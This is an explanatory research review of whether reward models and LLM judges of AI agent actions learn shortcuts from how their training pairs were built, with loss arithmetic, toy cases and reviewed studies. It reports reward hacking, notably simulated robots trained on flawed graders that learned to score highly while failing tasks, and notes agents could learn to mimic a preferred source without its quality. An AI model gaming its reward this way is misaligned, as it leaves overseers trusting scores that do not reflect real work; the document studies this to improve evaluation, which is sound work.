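# Testing whether a grader of AI agents' actions judges quality or how its training pairs were built

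## What does a grader of agent actions learn from, and what is a shortcut?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool, clicking on a web page or running a command. It reads the result of each action before taking the next. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and whatever the environment returned. A grader is a model that scores or compares an agent's actions. Researchers mostly use narrower terms for graders. A reward model outputs a number for a response or a whole run, a process reward model outputs a number for each step, and an "LLM judge" is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the comparing.

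A grader can help an agent choose its next action. The web agent in *WebOperator* (2025) proposes several candidate actions at each step, and its grader gives each a value between 0 and 1 before the agent executes any of them. Kim, Chae and colleagues point out in *Web-Shepherd* (2025) that grading on the web often has to happen before execution, because an agent that makes eight attempts at booking a flight to find the best one would buy nonrefundable tickets along the way. Graders also filter data. In *ToolRM* (2025), Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues used a grader of tool calls to select training examples and got better fine-tuned models from less data. Graders can also supply reward. The one in *PAIR* (2026) scores each step while an agent trains by reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. A grader that ranks candidates or supplies reward usually compares one agent's actions with other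 actions by the same agent, but its training data often look quite different.

### The pairs and the loss

A developer rarely has a true quality score for every action, so many graders learn from comparisons. An action pair holds two candidate actions for the same step, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). A trajectory pair holds two whole runs at the same task, labelled the same way. The method predates language-model agents. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) recounts that Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to pairs of trajectory fragments in 2017. By 2024 the method was also being used to train language-model agents. *Trial and Error* (2024) trained an agent on contrasting trajectories that included its own failed explorations. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*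 (2024) contrasted single actions, which it collected by letting an agent explore from points along an expert's run.

The difference within a pair can be small. In one example from the benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues, the correct tool call sets the argument player_count to 6, and the wrong one sets it to 5. The user might, for example, have asked for a game for six people.

The usual way to turn such pairs into a scoring function is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

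P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the grader's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the grader to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the grader scores the six-player call at 1.2 and the five-player call at 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability P of the correct order is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. If they are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is −(1 − P), so a pair has a large effect on the grader's weights while the grader ranks it wrongly, and very little once P is near 1.

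This loss has no separate term for quality. A grader can lower it by using any feature that distinguishes the chosen member from the rejected one, whether that feature is the number of players or the way the call's author arranges arguments. The pair construction is the procedure that produced the two members and their label. A construction shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of the pair construction, and that a grader uses in place of quality.

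Some graders are trained on other objectives. Kim and colleagues train theirs to write feedback and a verdict, and Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, train theirs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the better of two tool calls. The same problem arises because a grader can satisfy these objectives by using any feature that matches the label.

An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how strongly training pairs can amplify an arbitrary difference. A small chat model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels swapped it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both answers it wrote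 6.1. The experiment used chat data and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the answering model itself without a separate grader. It is therefore evidence about what pairs teach in general, but it doesn't establish what a grader of agent actions would learn.

### Five ways to build a pair, and what each can leave behind

Some training pairs set a reference action against one sampled from a model. Kim and colleagues had people carry out tasks on real websites and labelled each human action as chosen. At the same step, they sampled five candidate actions from various models and kept those that differed from the human's as the rejected actions, which gave them 40,000 step-level pairs. Agarwal and colleagues built pairs of tool calls, where the chosen call is the reference answer from a public dataset and the rejected call is a non-matching output from one of 11 open-weight models.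 In the running example, the reference action has 6 and the sampled action has 5, which is a fair comparison. But across the whole dataset, the chosen action always comes from the reference author and the rejected one from a sampled model. Any habit of either, such as a particular argument order or a tendency to fill in optional fields, then predicts the label.

A second problem with this construction is that the sampled action may be fine. Kim and colleagues give the example of typing "Sony Camera" straight into a search field instead of clicking on the search box first, where both actions lead towards the goal. They use rules to filter out such pairs, but the label on any pair the rules miss records only who acted and carries no information about quality.

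Some training pairs set a failed action against a written correction. The builder starts from a run that went wrong, finds the bad step, and has a person or a model write a better one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such method, CausalFlow, which finds the step responsible for the failure by intervening on it, then pairs that step with a validated correction. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mixes pairs of this kind with pairs that set a reference action against a sampled one. In the game example, the agent's own call with 5 players is rejected and the corrector's call with 6 is chosen. All the chosen actions then share the corrector's style. A corrector that has seen how the run ended may also write with confidence or details that no agent at that step could have had.

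**Strong model against weak model.** Building pairs this way takes the least work, because nobody has to judge the responses. Geng and colleagues took chosen responses from a model with 3 billion parameters and rejected responses from a model in the same family with 1.5 billion, using size as a proxy for quality. They acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. When that happens with the tool call, the correct call, with 6 players, is labelled worse than the one with 5. Because the label depends only on which model wrote the response, a grader that recognised the two models perfectly would score 100% without reading the request. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) criticises chat benchmarks built this way because graders can pass them by recognising the strong model's style.

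Li, Tu and colleagues weaken the link between which model produced a call and whether that call is chosen. They sample calls from five models, score each against a reference with a fixed rule, and pair a higher-scoring call with a lower-scoring one, so any model's call can be chosen or rejected. Calls from the better models will presumably still be chosen more often, which leaves a weaker source cue in the data.

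**Original against corrupted copy.** A script changes the 6 to a 5 and leaves the rest of the call alone. Both calls in the pair then have the same author, which removes most of the traces that the first three constructions leave. The corruption still leaves its own trace. If the script always lowers a number or always drops an argument, a grader can learn that smaller numbers or shorter calls are bad. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrupt whole trajectories in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Some of their rules swap a constraint, insert an unneeded tool call, or make the agent retry blindly after an error. In other cases, a language model makes a small edit to what the agent tells the user but leaves the recorded tool calls and outputs unchanged. Such an edit can make the text disagree with the record. If a grader notices, it is hard to say whether it has detected the editing or a real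 fault, since an agent that misreports its tools really is worse. About 70% of the trajectories in their benchmark come from ordinary runs, partly to keep the errors realistic, and they balance the pairs by length and by the share of text that comes from tools.

**Successful run against failed run.** The outcome of each run determines its label. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) pairs an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task, but uses the pairs to steer the agent's internal activations, not to train a grader. The obvious shortcut is length. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), the failed runs of three coding agents were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than the successful ones, so a grader trained on such pairs could learn to prefer shorter runs.

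Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, show that whether successful runs are longer or shorter than failed ones depends on which runs are paired. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But harder tasks take more steps and also produce more failures. When runs were compared within the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%), averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. A grader trained on one agent's runs across many tasks would therefore learn that shorter runs tend to be better, while one trained on pairs of runs from different agents at the same task would learn the reverse. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data do not settle whether an agent's successful runs are longer or shorter than its own failed runs at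 the same task, which is the comparison that matters most for reinforcement learning.

### Can a model read the source at all?

This matters only if the sources can be told apart, and in chat they easily can. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. Restricting the format of the responses lowered accuracy only slightly. For four smaller models, it fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text. Models from the same family are harder to separate, with 59.8% accuracy across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, where guessing gives 25%. Outputs from one model under different sampling settings are barely separable, with accuracy no higher than 60% for any two settings.

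Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence for agents in *Known By Their Actions*. They recorded the clicks, scrolls and keypresses of 14 models on shopping and information-seeking tasks, and identified the model with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of up to 96%. Two details limit how far this applies to graders. The strongest signal was timing, which the transcript given to a grader may not include, although a classifier retrained on randomly delayed traces regained most of its performance by relying more on what the agents did. The identifying patterns were also specific to the combination of model and harness (the software that connects the model to the browser), and identification fell to near chance on a different harness.

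Identification also took many events, with an average score of 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The sources of a trajectory pair should therefore be much easier to identify than those of an action pair. A single call with player_count set to 6 contains little that could identify its source, unless the agent's written reasoning is included. A grader won't necessarily use identifiable traces of the source, but Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that Bradley–Terry graders of chat responses do.

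### A toy case

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a grader would use the source even when it can also detect quality. Suppose each pair of tool calls contains two cues. The source cue is a habit of the reference author, and it favours the chosen call in 95% of training pairs. The quality cue is whether the number in the call matches the number in the request, and it favours the chosen call in 80% of them. The quality cue can be wrong because people sometimes write requests like "six of us and my sister", which means seven people. The two cues err independently.

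Write s = +1 when the source cue favours the first call and −1 when it favours the second, and define q the same way for the quality cue. The score difference that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss adds up the log-odds of the cues:

r(first) − r(second) = 2.94 s + 1.39 q

where 2.94 = ln(0.95/0.05) and 1.39 = ln(0.80/0.20). The cues conflict in 23% of training pairs. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the source cue wins every conflict, with a probability of 0.83 for the call it favours. On the training data that is the correct bet, because in 19 of every 23 conflicts the source cue is the one that agrees with the label. The grader has learned its data well.

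What happens next depends on the test pairs. The table adds, for comparison, a grader that knows only one of the cues.

| Test pairs | Both cues | Source cue only | Quality cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built the same way as the training pairs | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| No source difference between the members | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed: the source cue always favours the rejected member | 0% | 0% | 80% |

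When the two members of a pair don't differ in source, s has no effect and the two-cue grader uses quality. In reversed pairs, the feature that marked the chosen member in training now marks the rejected one. The grader gets every reversed pair wrong, including those where it could detect that the number was right.

A real grader may end up nearer the middle column than the left one because the quality cue reduces the loss only slightly once the grader has learned the source cue. A single cue that agrees with the label at rate a can bring the loss down to −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). That is 0.199 nats for the source cue and 0.500 for the quality cue, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. Both cues together bring it to 0.160. Learning the quality cue first would therefore reduce the loss by 0.193 nats, but learning it after the source cue reduces the loss by only 0.039. The toy case also makes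 the two cues equally easy to read, whereas real quality might depend on a file listing forty steps back while the source shows in the first few words. If the grader never learns the quality cue, its accuracy on pairs with no source difference is 50%.

The source cue dominates here only because it is the more reliable of the two. At 75% agreement, the quality cue would outweigh it in every conflict. Quality cues can also add up. Two independent ones at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, still less than the source cue's, but three that agree have 4.16, which is more. A grader that understands the task in several ways might therefore resist a shortcut that a cruder grader would learn, but experiments are needed to show whether actual graders do.

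### Why held-out accuracy does not help

The standard check on a grader is its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning the share of pairs kept out of training in which it scores the chosen member higher. Builders normally take these pairs from the same collection as the training pairs, so the source cue agrees with the label in 95% of them too. In the first row of the table, the grader that scores only on the source cue gets 95%, while the grader that scores only on quality gets 80%. Anyone who picked the grader with the higher held-out accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one, and a larger held-out set would make that mistake more certain.

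*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 68–75% as a good validation accuracy for a reward model and warns that higher accuracy "often means overfitting to annotation artifacts". This is a rule of thumb, and a high score can also mean that the pairs were easy. Li, Tu and colleagues found a related problem when grading tool calls. Their first grader, trained to predict a score for each call separately, learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in its training set and did poorly on tasks outside it. They switched to training on pairs to fix this, but a grader trained on pairs can learn how the pairs were built instead of which action is better.

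An action's source does carry information about its quality, because experts act better than sampled models on average. A grader that only compared experts with models could sensibly use it. But a grader that ranks eight candidates from one agent has no source difference to use, which is the situation in the second row of the table. Reinforcement learning could be worse, because an agent rewarded for looking like the chosen source can learn to look like it without matching its quality, which moves the agent's actions towards the third row.

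Telling the graders in the table apart takes a test in which source and quality no longer go together, or one that removes the evidence a judge of quality would need. Researchers use four kinds:

- They hide part of the input, either by training a partial-input baseline that never sees, for instance, the user's request, or by input ablation, which removes or replaces that part for an already trained grader and measures how its scores change.
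- They run a style-controlled test, which matches length, formatting or wording across the two members or deliberately sets them against quality.
- They make a counterfactual edit, such as changing 6 to 5 in an otherwise untouched call, and check whether the grader's verdict on the resulting minimal pair follows the change.
- They run a cross-construction test, which scores the grader on pairs from a different procedure, reversed pairs among them.

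## Do trained graders pick up how their pairs were made?

Graders trained on chat responses do pick up how their pairs were made. They learn which models tend to win, and they favor some models' writing on new prompts, although several of the measured effects are small. The closest evidence on actions comes from simulated robots, where graders with high test accuracy had learned shortcuts that came from how researchers generated the trajectories.

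### What graders memorise

The most direct evidence comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who measured counterfactual memorization. This is the probability that a grader ranks a pair correctly when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If graders trained on a pair give the correct order a probability of 0.9 on average, and graders trained without it give 0.4, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.5. A value near 0 is ambiguous, because graders could be getting the pair right either way or wrong either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two probabilities separately.

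Measuring this takes many graders, so the study trained 25 on different subsets of each dataset, with each pair present in 20 subsets and absent from 5. The data was split by user, so no grader was tested on users whose preferences were in its training data. Each grader started from a language model with 1 billion parameters, and a reduced rerun with 3 billion parameters gave strongly correlated results. Accuracy peaked after one pass over the data, but the graders were trained for three because the aim was to study memorization. They probably memorized more than a grader trained for use would. They were also not very accurate, at 63% on one dataset and 69% on the other.

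In PRISM, people scored up to four responses to their opening message from a pool of 21 models, and the winning model then wrote both candidates for the rest of the conversation. In COMMUNITY, a single model wrote every response, so a grader can't tell the chosen response in a pair from the rejected one by which model wrote it.

To find out what the graders had relied on, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities for each pair. Its inputs included 84 annotated features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request. It also received the dataset's own records, including which model wrote the response and how much more the user liked the chosen one (the user's margin). They then divided each prediction among the features with Shapley values, a standard way of assigning credit to inputs that act together. These are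 the results for PRISM, with the three numbers in each cell referring to pairs in training, held-out pairs and counterfactual memorization:

| Features | Variation explained when used alone | Average size of contribution to the full prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 27% / 12% / 2% | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.45 |
| User's margin | 36% / 30% / 21% | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0% / 0% / 1% | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.20 |
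| All features together | 56% / 52% / 39% | |

The source was the most important group of features for all three quantities, measured by average contribution. The graders consistently scored some models' responses above others'. When a low-ranked model had written the chosen response, the graders did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the graders learned which models win and then memorised the exceptions. The toy case predicts the first part of that conclusion.

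The graders also did worse when one model had written both responses, especially on pairs in their training data. This is consistent with the graders losing a useful cue. But the same-model pairs come from the later turns of conversations, so something else about later turns could explain the drop.

The two measures in the table give different results for how much the source matters for memorization. The source alone explains only 2% of the variation, compared with 21% for the user's margin. A feature that explains little alone can contribute a lot to a joint prediction if its effect depends on other features, and that may have happened here. Still, only one of these two reasonable measures supports the finding that the source is the strongest determinant of memorization.

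A regression like this can show that graders treat pairs differently depending on who wrote the responses, but not that authorship is the reason. The annotations cover tone, length, refusals and flattery, but not whether an answer is correct. So if one model's answers are more accurate than another's, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to the model's name. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had only five graders that had not trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and say that establishing causes would require controlled edits.

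In COMMUNITY, the user's margin mattered most for memorization, and facts about the user came second. The graders did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people stood out because about nine in ten had joined in a second recruitment wave, meant to bring in less educated participants. Their English and topics didn't differ noticeably from the others'. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the graders memorized a trace of how the dataset was collected.

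This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the one from PRISM. Education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that the data can hardly separate them. Both members of a pair also come from the same wave, so the wave alone can't distinguish them. If the graders had learned a general rule for second-wave users, they should have done well on held-out users from that wave, since most of the wave was still in training. They did badly, so it looks more like they memorised individual pairs.

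In both datasets, much of the graders' memorization was of pairs that were already easy. Pairs with a wide user's margin gained the most from being in training. This is partly due to the training loss in PRISM, which encouraged a bigger score gap when the user's margin was wider, but the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term. The graders' preference for longer, more complex responses also carried over to new pairs, while they had to memorize the cases where a short answer won.

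### Leaning towards particular models

A grader can favour a model's style without having seen that model's name, or even its output. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five publicly available graders of chat responses. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 models and calculated how probable each response was under ten open-weight language models. For each of the ten, they computed

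style match = log-probability per byte under this model − median log-probability per byte under the other nine

The subtraction matters because fluent, predictable text is probable under every model. A high style match means the text is much more probable under one particular model than under the others. They then correlated the style match with the grader's score.

The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each grader. Squaring a correlation gives a rough share of variation explained, so a typical model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how a grader ranks responses. The largest correlation for any one model was between 0.23 and 0.37, depending on the grader, or roughly 5% to 14% of the variation. The direction also varied by grader, with text typical of Llama 2 7B scoring lower with one (−0.21) and higher with another (+0.16).

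It is doubtful that all of this comes from the training pairs. All five graders tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. One grader dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so that grader can't have learned the preference from Qwen2.5's responses. Text typical of Qwen2.5 may be better on average, or it may have stylistic features that graders reward whoever wrote it. The correlations don't control for quality, so they can't show which explanation is right.

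Fein and colleagues also reduced the graders' biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position by deleting one or a few directions from the graders' internal activations. They consider the bias towards source style harder to fix because style is entangled with content, but their measurements only partly support this. A linear classifier could detect style from the activations with a score between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they deleted one direction, the score fell to about 0.54 in four of the five graders, closer to chance than most of the corresponding scores for length. This drop doesn't show that a grader would judge quality equally well without that direction.

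The language model a grader was built from can also bias its rankings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had graders based on three families of models (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Graders ranked responses from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than other graders did. The difference was statistically significant but slight. All the graders ranked the same responses, so differences in quality between the models can't explain it.

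This lean depends on what the grader was before it saw any pairs, so it isn't strictly a construction shortcut. But Malik and colleagues also found that graders trained on the Tulu preference data, which included responses from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's responses more than graders trained on the Skywork dataset did. That difference is closer to a trace of how the pairs were made, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

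The same work contains some evidence against a large source effect. On the benchmark's factual accuracy questions, a grader must pick the one accurate response out of four. Malik and colleagues compared versions where all four responses came from one model with versions where they came from a mixture of models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and graders' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. If graders relied heavily on recognising good models, the mixed version should have been easier. But the source may have been a weak cue, since any model in the pool could supply either an accurate or an inaccurate response.

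How the errors arose made more difference. Inaccurate responses were easier for graders to reject when a model was told to include subtle mistakes than when it made them unprompted. Deliberate mistakes may leave a recognisable trace, which would matter for pairs that set an original against a corrupted copy. They may also just be more obvious.

### Robots that scored well and failed

Accurate trajectory graders were already failing before language-model agents were common. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained graders on the movements of simulated robot arms tasked with reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon or scratching a patient's itch. To get trajectories of varying quality, they took an expert controller for each task and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, in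 steps of 20 percentage points. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories and labelled each pair using the task's true reward. The labels in this main experiment were therefore correct, unlike labels that record only who acted, which can be wrong.

After checking each grader on pairs from separate trajectories, Tien and colleagues used it as the reward for training a new controller:

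| Task | Grader's test accuracy | Success after training on the grader | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Each of the three graders scored the controller trained on it above the one trained on the true reward. The new controllers had therefore learned to get high scores, and the problem was with the graders.

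In most training trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as |d| grows. While d is positive, a grader that rewards −d gives the same scores as one that rewards −|d|. They differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. At 10 cm behind it, the first gives +10 and the second −10. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the grader had picked up a slight correlation between fast movement and reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

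Tien and colleagues varied several conditions to find out what made this worse:

- Irrelevant inputs often did harm. In the reaching task, performance improved almost linearly as they removed inputs such as joint angles. In feeding this didn't help, because the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the grader needed.
- Missing inputs did severe harm. A grader that couldn't see the food produced a robot that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, with 4% success, against 97% when the grader had all the relevant inputs.
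- Noisy labels led to worse robots while test accuracy stayed high. Some graders with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
- Scratching requires a particular combination of contact, movement and force. The grader failed to learn it even with more data and a larger network, and performance improved greatly only when the researchers supplied an input that said whether a scratch had occurred.

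Collecting fresh data didn't solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, the researchers added trajectories from the latest controller to the training pairs and retrained the grader. Test error stayed very low, but the controller still performed poorly. A simulated running robot was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and with at least 7,140 pairs, its grader largely agreed with the true reward, presumably because one visible input was enough to predict that reward.

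These graders had learned construction shortcuts, features that predicted the label only across the trajectories the researchers generated. The experiments don't show whether the graders also learned to spot the random actions themselves. The graders were small networks that read a short list of numbers at each moment, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how a large language model would do when reading a transcript. The study does show that a grader can learn a shortcut even when its training labels are correct and its accuracy on held-out trajectories is high.

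### Could the source be a fair proxy?

Better models write better responses, so a grader that prefers them may be judging each response on its merits. In PRISM, the graders' ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85.

Such a grader would even do worse when the weaker model wins. Suppose model A's responses are better than model B's by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a grader that can't recognise either model estimates the difference with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A's response is better in 84% of pairs, and the grader ranks 84% of those correctly. When B's response is better, it ranks only 68% correctly, because B's wins tend to be narrow. Some of the drop that Verhoeven and colleagues found for wins by low-ranked models would therefore appear even if the grader used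 no shortcut.

The two explanations differ in how accurate the grader can be on B's wins. A grader that ignores the source and makes unbiased errors should still rank more than half of them correctly, whereas a grader led by the source can fall below half. Human preferences are a poor basis for this check because some of B's wins reflect the user's lapses or odd tastes. Labels that a program can verify, such as whether a tool call contains the right number of players, would make the check much cleaner.

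The fair-proxy explanation fits Malik and colleagues' results less well. If graders built from Qwen rank Qwen's responses higher than graders built from Llama do, the two groups can't both be tracking the same quality. A fair proxy also can't help a grader rank candidate actions from a single agent.

Training on pairs of agent actions may encourage a grader to rely on authorship more than training on PRISM does. PRISM's users picked the winner themselves, so authorship predicted the label only loosely, whereas it predicts the label perfectly when an expert action is paired with a sampled one. However, a single tool call carries fewer traces of its author than a chat response does. The closest test of which effect matters more for language-model agents is whether graders of tool calls transfer between differently built pairs, as in ToolPRMBench.

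## Can the better action be picked with part of the input hidden?

A developer can check a set of action pairs for shortcuts before training any grader on them. If the better action depends on what the user asked for, a model that never sees the request shouldn't be able to pick it. A partial-input baseline tests this. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

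1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from both the training set and the test set.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The developer then compares the score with chance, which is 50% for pairs. This tests the dataset, because the model is newly trained and its score measures how well the remaining part of the input predicts the label. A high score means that a grader could do well on these pairs without the hidden part, although a grader that sees the whole input may still use that part.

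Researchers call a potential construction shortcut in the data an artefact, whether or not any grader relies on it.

### Labels that one sentence gives away

The test became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise, such as a photo caption, and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The label was therefore set before the hypothesis was written, as it is when a person writes a correction to an agent's failed action or a script corrupts a good one.

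Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

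The workers often wrote contradictions with "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The example in the workers' instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of entailment. None of these sentences is wrong, so a person checking items one at a time would probably not notice a problem.

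### When half a response is enough

In chat data, a grader can learn about as much from the first half of each response as from the whole. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, a workshop paper, trained Bradley–Terry graders on three preference datasets after cutting both responses in every pair to a fixed share of their length. They scored the graders on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of chat pairs. A longer version of *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) adds SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the responses. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench:

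| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Qi and colleagues describe truncating the training responses but not the RewardBench responses, so these scores show what a grader can learn from the start of a response. A second experiment, which also truncated the test responses, is closer to a partial-input baseline. On UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with either the whole response or its first half, 80% with the first fifth and 71% with the first tenth.

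Two graders with nearly the same overall score in the table had also learned rather different things. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

One explanation is that the opening of a response already shows its quality. Qi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The first sentence of each response gives its answer, and the rest only justifies it. But the opening may also reveal which model wrote the response. The longer response also stays longer when both lose the same share of their tokens.

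The effect in SHP doesn't depend on models having written the text, which rules out one version of the artefact explanation. Length, or any other habit that people reward, could still explain it. *InCo-DPO* (2025) removes differences between source models in another way, by sampling five responses per prompt from a single model. An existing grader's score for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with its score for the whole response. This is consistent with quality being visible early, but the same grader produced both scores, so any bias it has would appear in both. Responses shorter than 100 tokens also raise the correlation, because their two scores are identical.

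Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove most of the length cue. Hiding the prompt as well would show whether the model needs it to pick the better opening. If the model did just as well without the prompt, early quality would be a poor explanation for most of the effect.

The start of an agent's run may be of little use for predicting its outcome. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same agent at the same task. In 80,036 coding runs, a predictor told the failed run from the successful one 51.7% of the time after reading the first two turns, 54.3% after five and 65.3% after twenty. In a second collection, of 67,074 runs, accuracy stayed within one percentage point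 of chance (50%) through twenty turns.

These predictors used simple features such as message lengths and word frequencies, and a stronger model might find more. Even so, if a baseline picked the chosen run 85% of the time from its first five steps, the cause would more likely be a difference in source between the two runs than quality that shows early.

### What to hide when the items are actions

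Very few baselines of this kind have been published for agents, and there appears to be no published action-only or length-only score on agent preference pairs as of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that predict whether a run succeeded, which use success and failure labels instead of preference pairs.

The table lists five baselines that a developer could run on action or trajectory pairs. For most of them, a high score can have a cause other than a flaw in how the pairs were built.

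| What the model sees | Artefact that would raise its score | Innocent reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The action, without task or history | The reference author always fills in optional fields | Some actions are bad in any context, such as a malformed call |
| The agent's reasoning text | A corrector writes with hindsight | The reasoning contains a visible mistake |
| Length and formatting | One source writes longer calls or more bullet points | An agent that is stuck repeats itself |
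| The final message | One source always closes with a report of success | The message contains the answer that the benchmark grades |
| The task and history | The chosen action always comes first | None, if both actions share the history |

In the running example, one call sets player_count to 6 and the other sets it to 5. A model that sees only the actions, not the request, can't tell which is right, so it should score 50% on such pairs. On other pairs, a capable model may guess the request well. Suppose one action refunds an order, and the other refunds the order and closes the customer's account. Most users who want a refund want to keep their account, so the first action is more likely to be the better one.

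*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that language models do something similar. Given only the answer options to grade-school science questions, GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time, well above chance. Balepur and colleagues then read the written reasoning of three models. Some of it used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did, the question they guessed matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, and some models may have seen the questions in training. Still, a strong model that scores high from the actions alone could be inferring the missing request or exploiting an artefact of how the pairs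 were built. A simple word-count classifier can't reconstruct a missing request, so it is worth also training one. If it scores nearly as high, an artefact is more likely, though obviously malformed actions could also explain the score.

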